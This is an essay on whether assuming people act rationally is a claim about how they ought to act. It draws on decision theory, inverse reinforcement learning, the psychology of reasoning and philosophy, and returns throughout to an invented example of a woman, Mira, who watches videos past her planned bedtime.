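# Does assuming that people act rationally say anything about how they ought to act?

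## What is the rationality assumption, and what would make it normative?

The rationality assumption is that a person's behaviour maximises, exactly or approximately, the expected value of some reward or utility, given what the person believes. Roughly, people do what seems best to them. Researchers use the assumption to explain behaviour, to predict it, or to infer what people want from what they do. But people also use "rational" as praise and "irrational" as criticism, which raises the question of whether the assumption is normative. It would be normative if it set a standard that behaviour can fail to meet and that someone has reason to follow.

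Economists rely on the assumption most. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the foundation of modern economics and traces its influence into sociology, law and cognitive science. Researchers on user interfaces apply it to small everyday choices, such as how many words to type into a search engine. In a model described in the textbook chapter *Rationality* (Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta, 2025), each extra word takes the same time to type but improves the results less than the word before. With one setting of the model, the best query has about one to four words, which fits the data on real queries well. People who build AI systems that learn what people want also rely on the assumption. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that many designers of recommender systems presume that the item a user is most likely to engage with is the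 one the user finds most rewarding. Developers who train AI models on human feedback assume that people's choices reflect a reward function. These fields do not all mean the same thing by "rational". Even within AI, *(Ir)rationality in AI* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2023) found no unified definition of a rational agent.

### Beliefs, utilities and rewards

Suppose someone is deciding whether to take an umbrella on a long walk, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*. She thinks that it will rain with probability 0.6. The model usually represents beliefs this way, as degrees of confidence. Utility measures how much she prefers each outcome, say 10 for staying dry with her hands free, 5 for staying dry but carrying the umbrella, and 0 for getting wet. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible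 outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Taking the umbrella gives 5 whatever the weather, and leaving it at home gives 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she takes the umbrella if she maximises expected utility.

What she should do depends on how much she prefers one outcome to another, as well as on how she ranks them. If the utilities change to 8, 4 and 2, her ranking stays the same, but leaving the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4.4, compared with 4 for taking it, so she should leave it.

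Utility need not be selfish (someone can prefer giving to charity over lavish dinners), and it is not the same as money. Hornbæk and colleagues give the example of a choice between £50 for certain and a 50% chance of £100. Both options are worth £50 on average, but a person who always takes the certain £50 is not making a mistake if the second £50 means less to her than the first.

Most behaviour is a run of choices in which each one affects what comes next. For this, modellers speak of states, which are the situations a person can be in, and of actions, which are the options open in each state. (Decision theorists use "state" more narrowly, for things outside the person's control, such as the weather.) A policy is a rule that fixes which action the person takes in each state. A reward function assigns a number to states, actions or outcomes and stands for what the person wants; costs such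 as time and effort are negative rewards. Since rewards arrive at different times, modellers usually discount the later ones. They multiply a reward by a discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, once for every step of delay. The rational person then maximises the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that lies ten steps away counts for about 3.5 today. With γ = 0.5 it counts for about 0.01. Someone with a low γ is very impatient, but the model does not class impatience of this kind as irrational. It is one more fact about what she is maximising.

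Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021), in *Inverse Decision Modeling*, use the term "forward problem" for working out the best policy from a given reward function. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the researcher instead observes behaviour and looks for a reward function under which that behaviour would be the best, or nearly the best, that the person could do. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the IRL problem for behaviour that really is optimal.

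Human behaviour often is not, so researchers commonly loosen the assumption. In the model known as Boltzmann rationality, better options are more probable without being certain:

P(c) ∝ exp(β · U(c))

Here P(c) is the probability that the person chooses option c, U(c) is its expected utility, and β is a number, zero or larger, that sets how closely choice follows utility. With her original values of 5 and 4, the walker picks at random if β is 0, taking the umbrella half the time. If β is 1, she takes it about 73% of the time, and if β is 5, more than 99%. As β grows without limit, the probability that she takes the better option approaches 1. The formula comes from statistical mechanics, but it can also be justified in terms of limited effort. According to *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), researchers have used it to explain how people bet and to model how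 they look at adverts.

### Describing, judging and advising

A formula of this sort can serve different purposes. Bell, Raiffa and Tversky (1988), in *Descriptive, Normative, and Prescriptive Interactions in Decision Making*, distinguish between models of how people decide (descriptive), how an idealised rational person should decide (normative), and how to help real people decide better (prescriptive). They judge a descriptive model by its fit with observed choices, a normative one by whether it gives an acceptable idealisation of rational choice, and a prescriptive one by whether people who use it make better decisions.

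An experiment by McNeil and colleagues, which Bell and colleagues describe, illustrates the difference. The experimenters asked more than 1,100 patients, graduate students and physicians to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between two treatments. Of 100 people who have treatment A, 10 die during treatment and 38 are alive after five years. Of 100 who have treatment B, none die during treatment, but only 26 are alive after five years. One group read these figures as numbers of survivors and another read them as numbers of deaths. Although the information was identical, 37% of those who read about survivors preferred B, compared with 61% of those who read about deaths.

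A descriptive theorist has to account for that gap, but a normative theorist can still hold that wording ought to make no difference to an ideal choice. A doctor advising a patient has a harder job than either, because she must choose some wording and knows that it may sway the answer. She also can't simply ask the patient to resolve the inconsistency, because when the experimenters showed people that their answers conflicted, most were inclined to change one but were unclear which.

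Expected utility theory has served in all of these roles. Its predictions about people are often wrong, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this does not settle whether people should follow it. Bell and colleagues observe that economists who model consumers as maximising utility mostly want a first approximation of what consumers do and are not trying to guide anyone. Readers cannot tell from the mathematics which claim a writer is making.

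Researchers use "normative" in two senses that do not imply that anyone has a reason to do anything. Jarrett and colleagues call a model normative if it specifies the best behaviour relative to a utility function, whatever that function is. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, use the word for assumptions that a researcher needs to infer preferences but cannot get from observation alone.

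### Mira's evening

In an invented example, Mira sets a reminder at noon to close a video app at 22:00. She keeps watching until 23:00, and the next day she says that she regrets it.

The claim that Mira is rational isn't enough to predict what she would do at 22:00. A prediction also needs a reward function and a set of beliefs, and the facts of the evening include neither. We would expect her to close the app if sleep matters a great deal to her, and to keep watching if the next video matters more. In the second case it is a little odd that she set the reminder, but perhaps she had since learned something, such as that the videos were better than she had thought at noon.

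It is also hard to say what the claim would recommend, because the plan Mira made at noon, what she wanted at 22:00, and her judgement the next day are all her own, and one could side with any of them. By the next day she knows how the evening went, but she no longer has to give up a video.

### What normative force requires

For the claim about Mira to have normative force, some behaviour must count as a mistake. In *The Error Condition*, a philosophical article on what a principle of action needs to be normative, Fix treats this possibility of error as a condition on every such principle. On Fix's account, a principle can bind a person's action only if she can err with respect to it.

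Philosophers disagree about how to read the "can". Douglas Lavin, whose account Fix discusses, distinguishes demanding readings, on which Mira herself must be able to commit the error, from a weaker "logical" one, which requires only that some kind of action would violate the principle if she did it. The difference matters for perfectly rational beings, who never go wrong but might still be subject to standards. It matters less for Mira, because the demanding readings entail the logical one. If nothing she could do at 22:00, whether closing the app or watching until dawn, would count as a mistake, the claim fails on every reading. Fix pairs this condition with a more famous one, that a person must also be able to succeed ("ought implies can"). A standard that required Mira to compare every possible use of her evening before ten o'clock would probably fail this second condition.

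Standards that one can break are easy to come by, though. McPherson and Plunkett (2024), in *Authoritative Normativity*, imagine a treehouse club run by a seven-year-old called Lyra, who has decreed that everyone in the treehouse must wear a hat. An adult who puts a bare head through the door to announce dinner has broken the rule and need not care in the least. What Lyra's rule lacks is authority: the adult has no reason to do what it requires. (Authority here concerns a person's own reasons. It has nothing to do with anyone's power to give orders.)

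In *The Varieties of Normativity*, Baker distinguishes formal normativity, which belongs to any standard one can meet or fall short of, such as the rules of chess, from authoritative normativity, which belongs to standards one really ought to follow. The distinction depends on the word "really", and Baker concedes that the usual ways of marking it are metaphors, emphasis or further normative words. Baker also gives reasons to doubt that anything is authoritative in this sense. Still, most people recognise the difference between breaking Lyra's rule and breaking a promise.

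Calling an action rational does not settle whether a person ought to do it, because philosophers use "rational", as McPherson and Plunkett note, for anything from bare psychological coherence to normative authority. Expected utility theory is near the coherence end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes normative decision theory as a minimal account of rationality, one that sets aside which desires are appropriate and which beliefs are reasonable. Instrumental rationality requires a person's actions to fit her aims, so, as Baker points out, someone who most wants to commit murder but refrains is instrumentally irrational. Few people would urge him to commit the murder. So even if a researcher could show that closing the app at 22:00 would have maximised Mira's reward function, Mira could still ask why she should care about that function. A good answer would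 have to connect it with something she has reason to want.

Even if Mira did have reason to stop, it takes a further argument to show that the app's designer may lock it at 22:00. He might know too little about her evening, or it might be none of his business. This further argument, the warrant for others, would give a designer, adviser, state or machine grounds to rely on the standard when acting for her sake.

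Bell and colleagues favour helping people to decide, but they acknowledge the risks. They describe a Mr Johnson who cannot choose between two options, A and C. His adviser invents a third option, B, and Johnson finds that he prefers A to B and B to C. If he accepts that his preferences should be consistent, he must prefer A to C. He may have preferred A all along, or the adviser may have led him to that preference and could have led him to the opposite one by inventing a different option.

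Leaving people's choices alone is not obviously safer than intervening. The builders of recommender systems often aim only to reflect observed choices. In *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, Cailloux and Destercke (2017) object that such a system will also reflect users' cognitive limitations, including some that merchants exploit. They suggest that users might welcome protection. An app maker who lines up another video at 22:00 because Mira usually watches one knows only what her habits are. If he says he does it for her benefit, he has to justify that claim, just as the designer who locks the app does.

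### Why falsifiability is a different matter

Critics often complain that the rationality assumption is unfalsifiable, meaning that no possible observation would count against it. Falsifiability, a property of theories, is easy to confuse with the possibility of error, because both involve behaviour that fails to match a principle. Fix distinguishes them with two examples. If fruit falls faster than a proposed law of gravity allows, the law is false. If someone drives on the left along Route 66, the driver has done something wrong, and this does not count against American traffic law.

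If a researcher wrote down Mira's reward function in advance and predicted that she would stop at 22:00, her extra hour is evidence against the prediction. Someone who holds that she ought to have stopped then would count the extra hour as her mistake, not as evidence against their view.

Being falsifiable and setting a standard are separate properties. "Mira always watches in bed" is falsifiable: she would disprove it by watching from the sofa, but she would not be making an error. "People should keep the plans they made with a clear head" sets a standard, and it isn't refuted when people break their plans, however often they do so. Falsifiability doesn't give a theory authority or warrant either. If a company can forecast to the minute when Mira will stop watching, its theory has survived hard tests, but the company could use the forecast to help her get to bed or to keep her up.

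Falsifiability and the possibility of error are both lost in one case, when a researcher may choose the reward function after seeing what Mira did. Some reward function will fit whatever she did, so nothing she does can refute the claim that she is rational or count as a mistake by the standard of the chosen function.

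## Why might assuming that people act rationally not be a claim about how they ought to act?

A researcher who had predicted that Mira would close the app at 22:00 would normally change his model when she didn't. Perhaps she values sleep less than he thought, or her choices are noisier. He would not tell her off. Critics who deny that the rationality assumption is normative build on this habit, and their argument goes roughly like this:

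1. Researchers assume that people are rational in order to predict or explain what they do.
2. When someone's behaviour departs from the prediction, the researchers revise the model and do not blame the person.
3. A norm works the other way round. When behaviour departs from it, the person is at fault and the norm stands.
4. So the rationality assumption is not a norm.

The argument depends on researchers revising the model when it fails, and only some of them do.

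### Direction of fit

Philosophers describe the contrast between a prediction and a norm as a difference in direction of fit. The usual illustration comes from Elizabeth Anscombe's 1957 book *Intention*. A man goes round town with a shopping list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. Suppose the two lists are identical and include butter, but the man actually bought margarine. The man's list is fine and he bought the wrong thing, whereas the detective's list is wrong and should be corrected.

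A prediction about Mira is like the detective's list, because it has to match what she does. The reminder she set at noon is more like the shopping list, since its purpose is to guide her.

A theory can lose one of these roles and keep the other. The psychologists Elqayam and Evans (2011), in *Subtracting “ought” from “is”*, describe how this happened to logic. In the 1950s Bärbel Inhelder and Jean Piaget held that normal adolescents come to reason by the rules of formal logic. Peter Wason then devised problems that most people get wrong. In one, participants see four cards showing A, G, 3 and 7, and are told that if there is an A on one side of a card, there is a 3 on the other. They have to turn over only the cards needed to check this rule. By classical logic these are A and 7, since only an A paired with something other than a 3 would break the rule. About 10% of participants choose them.

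Wason gave up the claim that people reason logically, but he never seems to have doubted that they should, and he concluded that people are irrational. The critics say researchers don't keep the standard and fault people for failing to meet it, but Wason did. So their argument can show at most that the assumption is not a norm for researchers who revise it when it fails.

### Models that work "as if"

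Milton Friedman's 1953 essay *The Methodology of Positive Economics* gives the best-known defence of assuming rationality purely to make predictions. It is still among the most cited and most disputed writings on economic method. Some economists had complained that real business owners don't make the calculations that the theory of the firm assumes. Friedman replied that economists should judge a theory by its predictions, not by the realism of its assumptions.

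One of Friedman's examples is a tree whose leaves are denser where there is more sun. One can predict this pattern fairly well by supposing that each leaf tries to get as much light as it can, given the position of its neighbours, even though leaves don't try to do anything. In the same way, Friedman thought, one can predict an expert billiard player's shots by supposing that he works out the angles from complicated formulas, and a firm's decisions by supposing that it maximises its expected returns.

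The tree example considerably strengthens the critics' case. A leaf that grows in the shade hasn't made a mistake, and it has no reason to grow anywhere else. So a researcher can describe something as maximising, and predict its behaviour well, without claiming that it ought to behave that way.

The billiard player is a harder case because he can play badly. If he misses an easy shot, the model can be used to identify the shot he should have played, but he should have played it because he was trying to win. If he was letting his young daughter win, the same miss was a good shot. The model's formulas are the same in both cases, so the standard must come from his aim.

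Whether the assumptions are realistic doesn't affect whether they are norms. If billiard players turned out to solve equations in their heads, Friedman's model would be more realistic, but it still wouldn't be a claim about how they ought to play.

Gul and Pesendorfer (2005), in *The Case for Mindless Economics*, took the narrower view that economic theory is only about choices. They were resisting colleagues who wanted to test it with evidence from psychology and brain science. On their view, to call someone a utility maximiser is to describe a pattern in her choices, which economists then use to predict other choices. Evidence about what went on in her head cannot refute the theory, because the theory makes no claims about that. A post at Econlib (2006) agrees that evidence cannot refute a theory about something else, just as no study of cats could disprove a theorem about prime numbers,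 but objects that Gul and Pesendorfer come close to separating economics from psychology by definition.

If Gul and Pesendorfer are right, Mira's extra hour is evidence of what she preferred at 22:00, and an economist has nothing to add about whether it was good for her. They say a change improves her welfare if she would choose it, so "welfare" in their sense describes her choices and doesn't set a norm. A minister who wants to introduce a policy because people would choose it has to add a claim that a theory of choice doesn't contain, perhaps that people usually choose what is good for them, or that the state should respect their choices whether or not they do.

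Schipper (2009), in *How mindless is standard economics really?*, disputes that standard economics rests on choices alone. He argues that it has content no general choice procedure could reveal, and that economists make meaningful use of other evidence. If a utility function only summarises what Mira chooses, her choices can't fall short of it, but perhaps her choices can if economists have some other way to learn about her utility. Even then, evidence about her feelings is as descriptive as evidence about her choices, so showing that she has reason to do better would take a further argument.

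### Why weak passwords can be rational

In the textbook chapter *Rationality*, Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta explain that users who pick weak passwords put other goals first, such as saving effort, so what looks like laziness can be a rational adaptation. They also offer a rational explanation of forgetting, in which the probability of recalling a password is proportional to the probability of needing it. Yet in the same discussion they call reusing passwords unwise because it exposes accounts to attack.

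A good explanation of a person's choice can be consistent with advice against it, because the explanation depends on what the person believes and the advice depends on the facts. Suppose that using a strong password would take a user five minutes a month, and that she thinks the chance of a break-in is one in a million. Given that belief, a weak password is the better choice. If the real chance is one in a thousand, her belief still explains why she chose the weak password, but a friend who knows the real figure would tell her to change it.

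A designer also can't work out what he should do from the explanation, any more than from a forecast of Mira's bedtime. He could make strong passwords easier to use, or he could exploit her dislike of effort. Hornbæk and his co-authors note that commercial sites sometimes deliberately make an option take longer to promote others.

The critics shouldn't claim too much from this example, though. Calling the user "rational" isn't neutral, because it defends her against a charge of carelessness. That defence would be pointless if no behaviour could count as careless. But explaining her behaviour this way doesn't mean approving of the password or her goals.

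### Keeping "ought" out of the psychology of reasoning

Elqayam and Evans want psychologists to stop measuring human thought against standards such as logic or probability theory. They write that people usually achieve their goals, but that this is "an observation to be accounted for, rather than obligation to be fulfilled". They take linguistics as their model. "I don't know nothing" is grammatical in African American Vernacular English, so a linguist describing that variety has to include the double negative, even if schoolteachers object to it.

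Their main worry is that psychologists use data to choose between norms, when data can't show which norm is right. For example, two teams drew opposite conclusions from Wason's card problem. Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater argued that the cards most people choose are the best ones for gaining information about whether the rule holds, so they took information theory as the right standard. Keith Stanovich and Richard West found that the most able participants tended to give the logical answer, so they took logic as the right standard, though they have since given up this way of arguing. The teams disagreed because they used different people's answers to pick the standard, and no further experiment could show whose answers ought to count.

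Inferring how people ought to act from an assumption about how they do act raises a problem that philosophers associate with David Hume, which is how to derive an "ought" from an "is". Elqayam and Evans give a simpler example: people naturally fear heights, therefore we should not fly in aeroplanes. The argument needs the further premise that we should act on our natural fears, which few people will accept once they see it stated. Philosophers still dispute whether such inferences always fail, but Elqayam and Evans think psychologists who rely on them have the burden of proof.

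Elqayam and Evans apply their proposal only to basic research. They mention that therapists can help problem gamblers by teaching them probability theory, and they accept that this work requires judging that the gambling is bad for the person. Someone who designs an app to help Mira get to sleep is also doing applied work, so their argument for avoiding norms doesn't cover his work. *A role for normativism* (2011), a commentary on their article, objects more generally that some questions call for norms even if others don't.

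The other limit is that the critics object only to an evaluative "ought", as in "Poverty should not exist", and not to a directive one, as in "You must take the second exit from the roundabout". They think directives generally serve a goal, since the second exit is the one that leads where the driver is going. But a driver who wants to go there and takes the third exit has made a mistake. So a directive allows for error, although how much the mistake matters depends on whether he had any reason to go there. The critics overlook this. A researcher who sees the driver take the third exit could decide that he wanted to go somewhere else, or that he wanted to go to the same place and went wrong.

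Another commentary, *Just the facts, and only the facts, about human rationality?* (2011), objects that reasoning is a competence and that competence is itself a normative concept. This seems right in the ordinary sense of the word, since a competent driver is one who drives well. Elqayam and Evans say they use "competence" as the linguist Noam Chomsky does, for a value-free description of what people know. That works well for grammar, because a community of speakers can hardly be wrong about its own grammar as a whole. It fits reasoning less well, because a whole town could wrongly believe that a coin that has landed heads five times is due to land tails.

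### Does a norm come in with the model?

Some models of behaviour start from a theory of how people ought to reason, so they might seem to include a norm. The clearest case is rational analysis, which the psychologist John Anderson set out in his 1990 book *The Adaptive Character of Thought*. The researcher states the mind's goal in a task, describes the environment, and makes as few assumptions as possible about mental limits, then works out the best behaviour and compares it with what people do. For instance, mobile apps tend to put useful information in certain places, so the best place to look first in a new app is where earlier apps had it. *Rationality* reports a study in which people's gaze tended towards the top-left quadrant of the screen, and explains this as an adaptation to where information usually is.

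The researcher typically works out the best behaviour using probability theory and decision theory, which many people regard as theories of how one ought to think and choose. But if people looked somewhere other than predicted, a researcher following Anderson's method would revise his account of the goal, the environment or the limits, because he would treat the mismatch as an error in his description, not in people's behaviour.

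Someone might use traffic law to predict that cars will stop at a red light. The prediction is good partly because the law binds drivers, but they have to stop because of the law, not because of the prediction. Likewise, people may have reason to follow probability theory, but that claim would need its own defence, because predicting accurately where people look doesn't show that they ought to follow the theory.

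Oaksford and Chater, who built on Anderson's work, argue that a model of this kind must also have a normative justification. Otherwise, being rational would only mean agreeing with other people's intuitions, as a musician is in tune by matching the orchestra. As Elqayam and Evans reconstruct the argument, people reason roughly as probability theory requires and succeed by doing so, so probability theory is the right standard. The conclusion contains an "ought" that the premises lack. One could add the premise that people ought to reason in whatever way brings success, but then they would be obliged to follow probability theory only where it helps them succeed.

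### Does having beliefs already require rationality?

The philosophers Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett both hold that a researcher who attributes beliefs and desires to Mira is already treating her as largely rational. So they deny that the researcher can, as the critics suppose, first find out what Mira believes and wants and only then assume that she acts rationally.

Davidson called the requirement the principle of charity. In one of his examples, you and a friend watch a ketch sail by, and your friend says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Both boats have two masts, but the smaller one stands in a different place on each. If your friend has good eyesight and a clear view, he is more likely to be using "yawl" for boats that you call ketches than to have misjudged the mast's position. You work out what he means by assuming that he is mostly right about what he sees. Davidson thought that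 all interpretation works this way, and that if we could not find a largely consistent and true set of beliefs in a creature's behaviour, we would have no reason to think that it had beliefs at all.

Dennett's intentional stance is a method of prediction. You treat something as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. The method relies on an "ought", but Dennett applied it to chess computers and even thermostats. A thermostat has no reason to keep the room warm, so predicting its behavior this way doesn't imply that it ought to behave that way.

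To interpret Mira, we have to assume that she is largely rational, but it is hard to derive from this any demand on how she ought to act. She easily meets the condition even if she watches for an extra hour. Davidson wrote about people who act against their own better judgement, and he took them to have beliefs and desires like anyone else. A creature that broke the condition so thoroughly that nobody could make sense of it would have no beliefs to reason with, so it would not be a bad reasoner, just as pebbles scattered on a chessboard are not an illegal position.

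Part of the reply still holds. If Mira really intended at noon to stop at 22:00, carrying on after that conflicts with her intention, and this is part of what it is to have the intention. So when we describe what people believe and intend, we may already be describing states that their behaviour can conflict with. This makes error possible, but it doesn't tell us whether Mira had reason to carry out the intention or drop it.

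Stephen Stich doubted that interpreting people requires assuming so much rationality. In a 1981 paper on Dennett, he described a boy at a lemonade stand who gives a customer the wrong change. We can understand the boy as someone who knows what coins are and wants to give the right change, but has got the sum wrong. According to Stich, we reach this description by thinking of what someone like us, who makes mistakes in arithmetic, might do in his place, rather than by asking what an ideally rational boy would believe. Dennett replied that we won't find a stable answer if we ask exactly what the boy believes about the sum. That may be so, but it affects a small part of what we say about the boy, and we still treat him as someone with beliefs.

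In his 1990 book *The Fragmentation of Reason*, Stich concluded that if we can interpret people only so far as they resemble us, no one need care about being interpretable. A creature could reason much better than we do and be so unlike us that we couldn't understand it. It would have no reason to make its reasoning worse so that we could.

### Can experiments show that people are irrational?

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued in a 1981 article that people's underlying ability to reason must match the standards of good reasoning. He said the standards come from ordinary people's intuitions about which inferences are sound, once someone has put those intuitions in order, and that psychologists have to rely on the same intuitions when they describe the ability. On his view, if people do badly in an experiment, they may have made a slip, fallen for something like an optical illusion,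 or never learned some piece of mathematics, or the experimenter may be using the wrong standard.

Some of Cohen's argument is a fair warning about the experiments. Elqayam and Evans, who don't share his view of norms, also find it odd to test people's rationality with rules that nobody has taught them. And Cohen's account does leave room for error, because people can still make slips.

Cohen's view doesn't help much as a reply to the critics, though. Cohen would have us change a proposed standard if most people still reject it after careful thought, and the critics say this is how we treat a description.

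Stich and the psychologist Richard Nisbett had published the main answer a year earlier, when they criticized a similar view held by Nelson Goodman. They pointed out that people can be comfortable with bad reasoning. Many gamblers believe that black is more likely after a long run of red, and some would still believe it after thinking it over. If considered intuitions set the standard for good reasoning, these gamblers would be reasoning well, even though they are wrong about a fair roulette wheel.

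Cohen could say that such gamblers haven't thought hard enough and would change their minds if they understood that the spins are independent. Many probably would. But then we are correcting their intuitions using what we know about roulette wheels and probability, so the standard no longer comes from the intuitions.

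## Can every behaviour be made to look rational after the fact?

A short proof shows that any behaviour can be made to look rational if the researcher may choose the reward function after seeing what the person did. This supports the common objection that the rationality assumption can't be normative, because nobody could ever violate it, only if a person's reward function is nothing more than whatever her behaviour maximises.

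### A reward function for any behaviour

Take any deterministic policy, meaning one that picks a single action in each state and leaves nothing to chance. Give the person a reward of 1 whenever she takes the action that the policy picks, and 0 whenever she does anything else. The policy is then optimal:

1. No step pays more than 1, so no policy can be worth more than 1 + γ + γ² + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − γ). With a discount factor γ of 0.9, that is 10.
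2. Someone who follows the policy earns 1 at every step, wherever she ends up, so the policy is worth exactly 1/(1 − γ).
3. Someone who departs from it in some state earns 0 at that step. Even if she earns 1 at every step afterwards, her total from that state is only γ/(1 − γ), or 9.

So no policy does better, and no other policy does as well from every state. The argument doesn't depend on how the environment works. Armstrong and Mindermann use this reward function in their own proofs, and *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) proves a similar result that also covers policies that involve chance. If Mira tosses a coin each night to decide whether to keep watching, some reward function makes that optimal too, although under that function, watching every night is equally good.

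For the day of the reminder, the researcher could assign Mira a reward of 1 each for setting it at noon, ignoring it at 22:00, watching until 23:00, and saying the next day that she regrets it. By this standard she did everything right, but this reward function only copies her behaviour. To complete it, the researcher must already know what she does in every state. If he has seen her only on weekdays, he can't use it to predict what she does on Sundays.

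An even simpler reward function gives the same reward, say 1, whatever happens. Every policy then has a value of 10, so all of them are optimal, whether Mira watches until dawn or throws her phone into a canal. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls the reward function that is zero everywhere "trivial" and notes that there are other trivial reward functions.

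*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) discusses the further assumption that a person with several equally good options takes each of them at least sometimes. Researchers can use this to exclude a constant reward. If Mira never closes the app at 22:00, closing it can't be one of her best options, so her reward isn't constant. The paper acknowledges that the assumption may be demanding, and it does seem to be, since plenty of people don't care which side of the bed they sleep on but always sleep on the same one. The assumption also doesn't exclude the reward of 1 for whatever Mira does, because that reward makes her actual choice the only best one.

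### Rewards that depend only on the state

It may look like cheating to reward Mira for the very act that the researcher wants to explain. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell worked out which reward functions make a given policy optimal. Their condition for a finite set of states, which The Gradient's *Learning from humans* writes out, covers rewards that depend only on the state a person is in. They label the actions so that the policy takes action a₁ in every state. The policy is optimal if and only if, for every other action a,

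(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

The terms are:

- R is a column of numbers, one for each state, giving the reward for being in it.
- P₁ is a table of probabilities for action a₁. Each row stands for a state she might be in now and each column for a state she might be in next. Pₐ is the same table for action a.
- I is the identity matrix, which has 1s on its diagonal and 0s elsewhere.
- (I − γP₁)⁻¹ equals I + γP₁ + γ²P₁² + …. Multiplied by R, it gives the discounted total reward that she can expect from each state if she follows the policy for ever.

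Multiplying these totals by P₁ − Pₐ compares taking action a₁ now with taking action a once and then returning to the policy. The inequality must hold in every row, so a single departure can't make her better off in any state. It follows that a longer series of departures can't either. The reward for the present state doesn't appear in the comparison because she gets it whichever action she takes, as Oh's lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* show in deriving the condition.

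A constant reward always satisfies the condition. It makes every state worth the same, so it makes no difference where an action leads, and the left-hand side is zero.

Mira's case needs only two states. The app is either open, with reward R₁ at each step, or closed for good, with reward R₂. She can continue or stop while it is open, but her actions have no effect once it is closed. With γ = 0.9, always continuing is worth 10R₁. If she stops, she gets R₁ now and R₂ at every later step, for a total of R₁ + 9R₂. So "always continue" is optimal exactly when R₁ is at least R₂, and "stop" is optimal exactly when R₂ is at least R₁. Ng and Russell's condition gives the same result. For "always continue", the row for the open state is 10(R₁ − R₂), and the row for the closed state is 0. With R₁ = 1 and R₂ = 0, continuing is worth 10 and stopping is worth 1.

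So some pair of numbers fits whichever she does. Her behaviour still rules out some pairs, because if she always continues and is choosing optimally, R₂ isn't larger than R₁. But the researcher can't tell from it whether R₁ is larger or the two are equal, or how large any difference is.

That evening she watched for an extra hour and then stopped. No policy in the two-state model fits this, because a policy picks one action per state, so she would either always keep watching or always stop when the app is open. But the researcher is free to choose the states as well as the rewards, so he can split the open state into one before 23:00 and one after. If the reward is 1 for an open app before 23:00, 0 for an open app afterwards, and 0.5 for a closed app at any time, it is best for her to watch until 23:00 and then stop.

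Ng and Russell knew that many reward functions would fit the observed behaviour. Their algorithm looked for the one under which the observed policy outperformed the alternatives by the widest margin, which excludes a constant reward if another reward fits better. That is a sensible way to pick one answer, but Mira's behaviour doesn't imply that she wants whatever makes her choices look best by the widest margin.

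### Choosing the beliefs instead

Even if the researcher has fixed in advance what Mira wants, he can still choose which beliefs to attribute to her. Dimitrakakis (2014), in a short blog post called *The unfalsifiability of rationality*, imagines a psychological experiment in which each subject makes a series of observations and acts after each one. The researcher assumes that each subject has beliefs about what she will observe next, given all that she has seen and done, and that she maximises expected utility. Dimitrakakis argues that even if the utility function is fixed, the researcher can find beliefs that fit any sequence of actions, provided that he allows enough possible beliefs.

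With the walker's original utilities of 10, 5 and 0, leaving the umbrella at home is best if she thinks the probability of rain is 0.5 or less. If she leaves it at home under black clouds, the researcher can suppose that she expected them to blow over. To explain a stranger choice in this way, the researcher has to suppose a stranger belief. If Mira wants sleep more than anything and still watches until 23:00, perhaps she believed that stopping earlier would keep her awake.

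The argument works when utility depends only on outcomes and the researcher may attribute to the subject any belief about which outcomes her actions lead to. But Dimitrakakis lets utility depend on her actions as well as on what she observes, so the claim isn't quite true as it stands. If she dislikes pressing a certain button so much that nothing could make up for it, no belief about what happens next will make pressing it her best choice.

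Dimitrakakis advises forgetting about formal rationality and discussing which models are reasonable. He suggests applying Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, by betting that most subjects put most of their confidence in simple models of the world. Testing that bet also requires an alternative hypothesis in which subjects' beliefs are "unreasonable", and there is no obvious way to construct such beliefs. Dimitrakakis settled for "oracle" beliefs, which give the highest possible probability to whatever actually happened. He tried the method on algorithms whose beliefs were reasonable, and it seemed to support the hypothesis that they were. This is weak evidence, because he reports no figures and no trial on people in the post, and he doesn't claim to have checked whether the method also detects unreasonable beliefs, as a useful test must.

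### "False or vacuous"

Economists have known about this problem since at least 1937, when Paul Samuelson wrote that any observable behaviour might conceivably result from maximising utility. But economists also make much more specific claims about what people maximise, and critics accuse them of switching between these and the general claim that people maximise utility.

John Quiggin (2011) made this complaint in *The poverty of rationality*, during a dispute with Stephen Williamson, who had criticised Quiggin's book *Zombie Economics*. Williamson argued that people who think they have observed irrational behaviour have the wrong model and should think harder. Quiggin agreed that any consistent pattern of choice can be written as the maximisation of some function. He thought this was just mathematics, which proves nothing about how people think and gives no reason to object when economists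 write choices that way.

Quiggin objected to how Williamson used it. Williamson had called optimisation a key principle of macroeconomics since the 1970s. Quiggin replied that if all behaviour is optimisation, Keynesian, Marxist and even Freudian models satisfy the principle too, and it has no content. In their models, economists usually make a much stronger assumption, that people are farsighted egoists who maximise the expected utility of what they will consume. So the assumption that people maximise their self-interest is, in Quiggin's words, "either false or vacuous". He credits the point to William Hazlitt, who wrote about self-love and benevolence in the early nineteenth century.

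A commenter on the post pointed out that economists have options besides assuming that people are crude egoists or giving them an arbitrary utility function. George Akerlof and Rachel Kranton, for instance, draw on psychological and social research about identity and build rational-choice models on what they find. Restricting the utility function in this way can make the assumption of rationality testable again.

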